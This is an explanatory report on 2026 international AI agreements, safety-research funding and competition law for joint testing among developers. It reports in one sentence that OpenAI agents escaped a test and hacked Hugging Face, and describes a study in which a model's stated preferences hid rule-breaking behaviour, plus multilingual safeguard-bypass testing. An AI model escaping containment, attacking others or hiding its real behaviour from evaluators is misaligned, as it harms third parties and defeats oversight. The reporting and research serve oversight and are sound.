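The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that their public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and consider whether certain uses need a ban. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Parties from outside the organisation help pay for the parties' meetings. The convention exempts national defence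 and most research on systems not yet in use, and it lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. A frontier developer could therefore train and test a dangerous model internally without falling under the convention's main rules.

Later summits attracted more signatories. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, signed the New Delhi Declaration, which MeriTalk describes as non-binding. "Secure and trusted AI" is one of its seven themes, alongside economic growth, AI for science and training for workers. The declaration requires little of each member, as Barrett's models would predict for an agreement this broad.

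### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The full text of the appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), carries the names of 22 leaders, two of them Finnish. It makes three requests of three different groups.

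The leaders first ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. This resembles the release ban described at the start, except that each company would write its own protocol, including the mandatory test. No company signed the Call. Evaluators should be "qualified" and have "sufficient" access, but the leaders didn't decide who certifies an evaluator, whether access includes training records, or what happens to a model that fails.

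Governments and regional organisations, the second group, should co-ordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". This is the closest the Call comes to shared provision. Norway could act on it by sending its test results to Kenya, lending Kenya a few specialists, or helping to pay for a testing laboratory in Nairobi. The text allows all three, though their costs range from almost nothing for sending results to possibly millions a year for the laboratory.

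Finally, the leaders want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution". It should be able to set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain capability levels. Research isn't among its tasks. "Enable verification" might mean employing inspectors or only approving the methods that national inspectors use. UN members could do what the Call asks and still reject the idea after exploring it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call sets no thresholds and creates no agency or compulsory testing system.

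Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the possible institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors can visit nuclear plants because states have signed binding agreements to admit them. An AI counterpart would need similar agreements before its staff could enter a company's data centre. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that UN secretary-general António Guterres supported exploring the idea.

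The countries that stayed out had different reasons. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (quoted by VOA). The British prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that some absentees may have wanted to launch a text of their own, and France did produce one seven weeks later.

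Some critics thought the approach too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, and thought prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. His argument is strong for the EU, which can already fine developers under the AI Act. It is weaker for Iceland or Kenya, whose governments have little power over a developer in California. The Call does not prevent the EU from enforcing its law while a worldwide agreement is negotiated.

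At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, suggested a narrower start. According to ChannelNews, he proposed beginning with agreements every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification good enough for states to check one another's promises. None of the texts that followed in November contains a ban on using AI to design biological weapons.

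### The Paris Call

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video. Unlike the September appeal, the resulting text has companies as well as states among its signatories. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts only six states and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but his government didn't sign.

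The first group of clauses concerns evaluation. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agree to publish their "non-sensitive" findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. It could hold testing tools, risk assessments and instructions for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

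The repository would be a public good in the strict sense, and it is the clearest example of joint provision in any of the 2026 texts. But the signatories named no host, budget or opening date, and each can decide for itself which findings are too sensitive to publish. Test questions also become less useful once they are public, so the repository would suit methods and results better than the questions themselves.

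The second group is about responsibility. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Each country decides what those standards contain, so this clause requires little of a company where the authorities haven't set any. Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits no outside evaluators today could cite either phrase to keep refusing them.

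The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can stop any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers models that customers never see, which most rules on sales miss. It doesn't cover copies that other people have downloaded, and it lets developers decide when to use the mechanisms.

The wording weakens again on incidents. The signatories say they are committed to sharing information and early warnings, but they only see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments did take on one definite task. They are to offer confidential channels where employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation, which a ministry can do with a few lawyers and a secure website.

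Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth. The Call contains no shared limits on risk, so a developer could test a model, publish alarming results and release the model anyway without breaking any of its promises. Macron described the outcome more favourably, saying he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on independent evaluation, alerts after serious incidents and developers' responsibility. The list of signatures doesn't support "everyone", because the United States did not sign, even though Bessent took part.

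A better defence of the Paris Call is that companies sometimes keep public promises that nobody can enforce. At the Seoul summit in 2024, developers promised to publish their safety policies, and many did. Employees and journalists could then hold the companies to those policies. But publishing a policy is easy for a company, and we can't infer from Seoul whether a developer would delay a profitable model because of a declaration. The fines under the AI Act don't strengthen this defence, because they would exist without the Paris Call.

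### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, signed neither the Call nor the Paris text, but they made arrangements with each other. After Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for serious incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

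Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The American and Soviet governments set up that link in a 1963 memorandum, which specified the circuits and divided the cost of leasing them. The AI channel needs little equipment but more rules, because a government can send a warning only if it knows about the incident. In a nuclear crisis each government knew where its own missiles were, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a company that hasn't yet noticed it or would rather keep quiet.

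Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is the only outright prohibition among the five understandings of 2026. It is also the least documented. VOA reports that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, so what is publicly known about it depends on the American minister's recollection.

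Bessent described it in two ways, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming drone would break a rule about any decision, but possibly not one about major actions. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who chooses every target or one who approves a whole day's list in a minute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in the VOA report that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

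In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower written promise, published by the White House, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but neither side can easily check that the other is complying, because an observer who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a machine decided to launch it. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the two countries' competition. Four days before his interview, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

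### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) reports that the group had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by June 2026, and that it has drawn complaints for being non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Also in June, nearly three dozen countries signed a related statement favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026).

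That June statement is closer to negative integration in Tinbergen's original sense than any safety agreement is, because the governments promised to limit their own rules so that companies could trade and invest more freely. An international AI agreement can therefore restrict regulators instead of developers.

Ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), consists mostly of shared beliefs about economic security. Its central part defines two things the signatories want to protect: "sensitive technologies", which include software and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage, and "critical infrastructure", which includes ports, power supplies and data networks. The signatories call protection a shared endeavour, but each continues to enforce its own policies.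 According to a footnote, some of them use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

The practical result is a plan for five working groups, the first on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and the last on security and resilience. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, and that the Emirati minister talked to a cybersecurity company about protecting models. The security group has no published mandate to agree on minimum protection against the theft of model weights, though such an agreement would help with a weakest-link problem.

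The declaration itself commits no money. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, with open questions about how governments would finance them. Both concern supply chains, not safety research. Anews reported that Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times still referred to ten nations.

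No state has signed all three of the autumn's written declarations. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Call and the Paris text. Britain and Japan signed the Paris and San Francisco texts. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call and the San Francisco text. In September these last three asked for mandatory testing, and in November they joined a plan for "pro-innovation" policy. They can do both without contradiction as long as neither text obliges them to pass a law.

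### The clauses on the ladder

The next table assigns the main clauses to the five functions and shows how firmly the members committed themselves.

| Agreement | Clause | Function | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | Consider whether some uses of AI need a ban | Forbid, if a party decides to | Parties "shall" do it |
| Council of Europe | Outside parties help pay for meetings | Pool money | Parties "shall" do it |
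| Call for Control | Test models before release, with independent evaluators | Set common standards | Leaders "call for" it |
| Call for Control | Share reports of serious incidents | Share information | Leaders "call for" it |
| Call for Control | Give every region access to expertise and evaluation | Depends on the method | Leaders "call for" it |
| Call for Control | Create an international institution | Set common standards, perhaps more | UN members should "explore" it |
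| US-China | Open a channel for incidents | Share information | Agreed, without published rules |
| Paris Call | Build a common framework for evaluation | Set common standards | Signatories are "committed" |
| Paris Call | Publish non-sensitive findings | Share information | Signatories "agree" |
| Paris Call | Create a public repository | Produce jointly | Signatories "agree" |
| Paris Call | Be able to shut models down | Set common standards | Developers "commit" |
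| San Francisco | Protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure | Set common standards | Signatories "affirm" it |
| San Francisco | Set up working groups | Share information | Signatories are "resolved" |
| Shenzhen | Keep humans involved in major military operations | Forbid | Spoken, on the American account |

Of the 2026 clauses, one forbids something, one would clearly have members produce something together, and none pools money. Most of the others concern standards and information, and ministers can agree to these without asking a parliament for funds or telling a company to give up a product.

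The agreements signed so far don't show whether governments find paying harder than accepting limits. Governments have set up no common fund, as we would expect if paying is hard in itself. But they haven't agreed to demanding, inspected limits either, and if those were easier, they should have agreed to some by now. The Shenzhen understanding doesn't count as such a limit, because nobody has to show that they are complying with it.

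Agreements that start out weak can still lead to joint funding. EMEP, the air-pollution programme, was already collecting measurements when governments agreed to finance it for the long term, so finance ministries could see what they would be paying for. The Paris repository has no host yet, and no ministry can estimate its share of the cost until someone works out what the repository would contain and who would maintain it.

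## What shared safety research and testing has been paid for so far?

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research into making AI systems do what people intend. The other governments, companies and charities in its coalition joined voluntarily, and no treaty obliges anyone to contribute. None of the political agreements signed in the autumn of 2026 set up a research fund.

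### Who put money into the Alignment Project

The fund began with a little over £15 million. In February 2026 new partners added £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

The governments of Britain, Canada and Australia take part through their AI safety institutes. Two British research-funding agencies also contribute. The corporate backers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The remaining backers are mostly philanthropic organisations, such as Schmidt Sciences, and private investors. The United States, China and the European Union are not among the backers.

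Contributions to the fund have been unequal. CIFAR, which runs the Canadian institute's research programme, committed C$1 million, or roughly £0.5 million (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A single American company gave about ten times as much as Canada. Britain started the fund and its partners chose how much to add, so it looks more like Olson's case of one actor that pays regardless of what the others do than like Barrett's treaties among equal members.

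The launch announcement, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), offered researchers up to £5 million of computing as well as grants. If the £27 million includes this computing, less of it is available for hiring people. Companies that apply may also receive venture capital, but an investor who takes a stake in a business and expects a profit isn't contributing to a public good in the way that a donor is.

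### How the coalition chooses projects

The first call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and the coalition funded 60, or about one in thirteen. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole £27 million went to them, the average project received about £450,000.

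Applicants first sent in a short proposal, which UK AISI's research staff assessed. Each shortlisted team then spent a few weeks improving its plan with a research sponsor from that staff. The sponsors did not judge the final versions, because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write. A separate panel reviewed the final versions, and a selection board made the funding decisions, as UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains.

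One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI system with as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero and also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides the fund's general direction. Under the fund's rules, reviewers must consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. But few people know this field well, so a larger fund would face potential conflicts more often.

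OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's £5.6 million grant doesn't influence which projects are selected and pays for more of those that experts had already approved. At the average grant size, it covers about twelve projects. OpenAI also argues that developers have no particular advantage in some theoretical work, and that outsiders should pursue ideas that may matter if today's main methods fail. The funded projects include one by economists at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on incentives for AI systems, and one by Stanford physicists on making training more predictable. A developer probably wouldn't need to finish either project before selling its next product.

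The members, however, keep control of some of their money. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms for its grants, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. CERN's members give up more control by accepting majority votes on the budget.

The Canadian money went to four projects, all at Canadian universities. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, so the first year costs C$660,000 in total. Brooks also counts these four among the sixteen projects of Canada's own safety programme, so adding that programme's funding to the Alignment Project's would count the same grants twice. Canada could have paid for the four projects without joining a coalition, although the researchers might then have missed the expert support that came with the coalition.

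The results can still help other countries. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, for example, is working on ways to estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. If a model fails dangerously once in ten million conversations, an evaluator in any country who runs a hundred thousand will probably see nothing wrong.

### What the grant holders owe

Researchers keep the intellectual property in their work but must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it. The licence doesn't guarantee that anyone else can use the work. The coalition decides on publication case by case and warns that projects with venture capital may have commercial information to protect. CERN has a stricter rule on publishing results.

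The British government pays researchers in monthly instalments, after they have done the work. It also recommended that projects funded directly by UK AISI last only four to six months, while the coalition recommended six to 24. Annual budgeting is a likely reason for the shorter period, since UK AISI planned to make its decisions in November and the government's financial year ends in March. Applicants complained that they could hardly hire anyone in that time. UK AISI answered that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable or ask to start in the next financial year.

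### The second round and an early result

In February 2026 the British government said a second round of grants would open that summer. By August applications were still closed, and UK AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. According to the same page, the first round awarded over £27 million, which was the entire announced fund. A second round of that size would therefore have needed new contributions, which no member was obliged to make.

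One of the first published results concerns "alignment midtraining", a popular technique for teaching models good behaviour. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text and later fine-tune it on examples of the conduct they want. This technique adds a stage in between, in which they train the model on documents describing its principles. They hope it will apply those principles in situations the examples don't cover. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the technique in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, with funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder.

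The researchers had models choose ships for trading voyages in an invented world. One model read 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about a charter of rules for making the choice. It then learned from 8,192 examples in which the ship that satisfied the charter was also the most profitable. In later tests where the charter and profit conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed so that the profitable choice broke the rules, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

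The two models gave similar answers when the researchers asked about the charter, and both expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit. An evaluator who had only talked to them would have missed the difference in their behavior.

The researchers also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised one model's compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent and another's from 26 to 37 per cent, both still too low to rely on.

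Baines and colleagues used publicly available models and their own version of the technique, and they acknowledge that companies may do it differently. Even so, the study is the kind of work a common fund should support, because a developer that relies on midtraining has little reason to publish evidence of its weaknesses. It's less clear how much credit the Alignment Project deserves, because Coefficient Giving also paid and might have funded the study alone.

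### A network of institutes

Governments have also shared the work of evaluating AI. In November 2024 the European Commission and nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States) formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its mission statement describes the members as technical organisations, and they joined to co-operate on the science of testing and safety rather than to regulate.

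At the launch, the American government announced more than $11 million from several governments and foundations for research on synthetic content, meaning the text, images and sound that AI systems produce. The donors kept their contributions separate. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years for its own research and development, Australia paid its national science agency, and the United States set aside $3.8 million through its foreign-aid agency, USAID. The other members could do nothing when the Trump administration dismantled USAID the following year, and it is doubtful that researchers received all of the American money.

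In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its co-ordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", which the United States had already removed from its own institute's name. The members later met in Seoul to continue work on a guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presents the guide.

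The narrower purpose may make the network easier to keep together. Two governments that disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe may both want to know whether a model leaks customers' bank details. But a network that only measures can leave each member to decide whether a bad result matters.

### Running one test in several countries

The network has published three joint testing exercises.

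| Date | What the institutes tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in different languages, with a separate exercise on cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan and Britain for the language tests |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Singapore for leaks and fraud, Britain for cyberattacks |

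The first was a pilot with one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to find out whether laboratories in different countries could run the same tests and get comparable results. The institutes learned that small differences in method could change a score.

The language tests were more ambitious. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, with English for comparison. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two models that anyone can download. Some prompts were requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, while others concerned privacy or copyright, or were attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Human reviewers and a language model evaluated whether the answers were acceptable.

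The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. A company that tests its product mainly in English may therefore release a model that is less safe for people who speak Telugu. The language model that served as judge was also less reliable in some languages, so an institute that used it without human reviewers could mistake an error by the judge for a weakness in the model being tested.

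Running the test in many countries at once caused several problems. A literal translation can turn a dangerous request into a sentence no native speaker would write, and the model's reply is then weak evidence about its safeguards. Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as an acceptable answer. If a model refuses to explain how to forge a document but describes the paper and ink that forgers use, a reviewer in one country might count that as a refusal and a reviewer in another as help. The institutes concluded that future tests need translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for reviewers and more thorough checks on the automated judge.

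Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, caused further difficulties in the third exercise. If one laboratory allows an agent fifty steps and another allows twenty, the same model may complete a task in the first and fail it in the second. The institutes therefore focused more on how to run such tests than on how well each model did. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States.

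Some members took part in the joint testing without running the models. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This difference matters if every country is meant to be able to check a model itself, so *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies each institute's role in each exercise, including who designed the tests and who had the means to run them. An institute that only translates prompts gains experience, but it still depends on others for computers and for the choice of questions.

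The institutes ran these exercises mainly with their own staff and equipment. Australia, for example, used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). This lets members contribute different things. Kenya has far less money for AI than France, but many Kenyans can tell whether a Swahili prompt sounds natural.

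The arrangement's weakness is that nobody has to organise the next exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no published joint test after the one in July 2025. The members may have tested models together in private since then. But a public benchmark's value depends on regular use, and companies released several generations of models in those sixteen months.

### Reports that everyone can read

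Sharing knowledge costs much less than sharing laboratories. After the 2023 Bletchley summit, governments supported an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. More than 100 experts worked on the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

The report reviews existing research and doesn't pay for new experiments. UK AISI provides its secretariat, so British taxpayers bear much of the cost of co-ordinating a document that every government can download free. A government that wants to influence what others read about AI risk can supply this public good cheaply on its own, but the report then depends on Britain's willingness to continue.

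The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 came about in a similar way. Singapore's government hosted the meeting, and the scientists contributed their time while their employers kept paying their salaries. The resulting research agenda came with no funding, but it could save the members of a future fund from arguing over what counts as safety research.

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members summarise research and serve as individuals, not government delegates. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. To the extent that UN staff support the panel, all member states share the cost through the UN's assessed budget, including those that opposed it. The other activities described here have no such way to make a reluctant government pay. The sums are small, though, and the panel has no laboratory.

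The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a much larger fund in 2024, and in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion. Voluntary contributions would help developing countries obtain skills, data and affordable computing power. Computers bought this way could run safety evaluations in countries that have no equipment for them, but they could equally be used for unrelated work, such as a chatbot for farmers or a tax office. A donor that cared mainly about safety would have to ask for part of the money to be set aside for it.

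### What members pooled and what they paid for separately

The table separates common money from national spending on related work.

| Activity | Who pays | Common money? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Three governments, companies, charities and investors | Partly, because each funder can set its own criteria and terms |
| Research on synthetic content, 2024 | Individual governments and foundations | No |
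| Joint tests | Each institute, mainly through staff and equipment | No, but the members share the work |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Britain, for the secretariat | No |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Singapore, as host | No |
| UN scientific panel | The UN, for staff support | Yes, for that part |
| Proposed UN fund | Voluntary donors | Yes, if they contribute |

A shared call for proposals helps even if each funder still controls its own grants. Researchers can fill in one form instead of five, and funders can see when two teams are planning the same experiment. But neither benefit requires any extra spending on research.

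It is hard to tell whether the coalition increased total spending. UK AISI's *Grants* describes other programmes that the institute ran at about the same time, including the Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project, and a programme on the wider social risks of AI, which supported 20 projects. The institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants to these programmes to try the Alignment Project. One ministry was therefore paying for overlapping work through several programmes, which makes it more likely that the coalition's funding replaced other spending instead of adding to it.

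The money that arrived in February 2026 is better evidence of an increase. OpenAI's grant paid for proposals that had already passed review in a round that was about to end, so some of those projects would probably have gone unfunded without it. But OpenAI could have cut other grants or some of its own safety research to offset the grant, and its announcement doesn't rule that out.

### How large the sums are

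The £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant. The next table compares this with other spending. The amounts cover different periods, shown in the middle column, so they are not directly comparable.

| Spender | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | First round, once | £27 million, or $36 million |
| UK AISI | Each year | About £66 million, or $88 million |
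| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Five years | C$50 million, or about $7 million a year |
| American AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Up to $10 million |
| Alphabet, capital spending | 2025 | $91.4 billion |

The Alignment Project is large for its field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of AI safety research, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The new fund was three times that amount, and larger than the yearly budget of either the Canadian or the American institute. (Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, an AI news publication.)

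This funding is tiny compared with what AI companies spend. Google's owner, Alphabet, spent $36 million on buildings and equipment about every three and a half hours in 2025. Not all of that was for AI, and a theoretical study of alignment needs far less equipment than a product with a billion users. The comparison is more worrying for research that requires experiments on the largest models. A £450,000 grant can pay a few researchers for two years, but not for the computers used to train such a model.

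The Alignment Project's £27 million is also small compared with the funding for earlier joint projects. It is about 2 per cent of what CERN's members owe for 2026. The closest amount is the influenza framework's $28 million, but manufacturers owe that every year, while the Alignment Project's backers have no obligation to make yearly payments.

Without a treaty, a voluntary coalition raised at least £27 million for AI safety research and distributed it to about 60 projects in eight countries within seven months of the launch. Competing developers paid into the same programme, and three governments took part without first agreeing on any restriction of AI. Nobody has yet shown that such a coalition can pay for research every year, or for a laboratory that needs the same staff and computers for a decade. A second round of similar size from the backers would be the first evidence that it can.

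## Can competing developers pool safety research under competition law?

The companies that gave money to the Alignment Project could deal mainly with a British government institute. Developers that set up their own joint programme must make agreements with one another, and these are subject to competition law (called antitrust law in the United States). The law usually allows rivals to share research costs, but it is much less likely to allow them to agree to delay product releases. It is therefore legally easier for companies to provide something together than to agree to restrict themselves, whereas Scharpf found the opposite among European governments.

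### Why a limit on output is suspect

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons.

Suppose five developers each planned to release a new model in March but agree to wait until September. None of them risks losing business to the others, and their customers lose six months' use of the new models, whatever the companies' motives. A joint laboratory can also weaken competition, for instance if its members stop trying to outdo one another, but it may produce a test that none of them would have paid for alone. A court has to look at the facts to tell which effect is larger.

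Safety is a weak defence for an output limit. An American engineers' association once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerously cheap engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) doubts judges would accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry, but concedes that they might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the companies.

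The EU's rule, now Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, dates from the Treaty of Rome and is one of the prohibitions that Scharpf described. It includes limits on "technical development" among its examples of prohibited agreements. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

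Two cases about car exhaust show how joint research can lead competitors to work together to delay new technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American car makers of using a shared research programme on pollution to hold back the equipment it was meant to develop. The car makers settled and promised not to obstruct such technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. The Commission objected to the three companies' agreement not to compete on cleaning the exhaust better than the law required, not to the technical co-operation itself.

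### What the research laws protect

In 1984, Congress passed a law to encourage joint research, and it later extended the law to joint production and to bodies that write technical standards. The law covers theoretical work, experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge such ventures by the rule of reason, even if the members have not notified the government.

The members can reduce the damages they might owe by telling the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days of signing, who they are and what they plan. They then qualify for what U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993) call a "single-damages limitation". If customers sue and prove a loss of $100 million, the companies owe $100 million plus interest and legal fees. Without notification, they would owe three times the loss.

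U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2019) excludes several activities from its definition of a joint venture, and so from its protection. These include exchanging cost, sales or price information that the research doesn't require, agreements that restrict what members sell, and most agreements that restrict their other research. These activities aren't automatically illegal, but the ordinary Sherman Act applies to them, along with triple damages.

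The EU uses a block exemption for such ventures rather than a notification procedure. An agreement is lawful if it meets a list of conditions. The current exemption runs from July 2023 to June 2035, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements* (2023). Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), all members must have access to the results, and competitors' combined market share must not exceed 25 per cent when they sign. A "hardcore" restriction, such as a limit on output or sales, removes the exemption from the whole agreement. Companies above 25 per cent can still co-operate, but they have to assess for themselves whether the benefits justify any restriction, and they may later have to convince a court.

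### Five developers and two agreements

Five leading developers might each pay $10 million for a common test suite. An independent laboratory would write tasks to test whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's network, and each developer would decide for itself how to respond to a bad result. This project would fit the US definition of a research venture well, and the developers should notify the antitrust authorities of it.

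In the EU, the answer depends on how regulators define the market. If they place the suite in a market for testing tools, the five may hardly compete there. If they treat it as a way of improving AI models, the five's combined market share probably exceeds 25 per cent, and the project would need an individual assessment. The five would have good arguments in that assessment, since the suite limits nobody's sales.

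The five developers could still undermine the arrangement by running it carelessly. Rivals can learn from a test on an unreleased model how capable it is and roughly when it will be released, so the laboratory should send detailed results only to the model's developer. Small companies should also be able to use the test suite on fair terms. Otherwise, if hospitals started to require a passing result, the five would control who could sell to them.

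Now suppose the same five developers promise not to release a model until it passes the tests. The tests are the same, but the promise restricts what each developer can sell.

| Legal question | Common test suite | Agreement to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Does the US research act protect it? | Probably | No |
| How would a US court judge it? | By its effects | Possibly as illegal per se |
| What could customers recover in the US? | Their actual loss, if the five notified | Three times their loss |
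| Does the EU block exemption cover it? | Perhaps, depending on the market | No, because it limits output |

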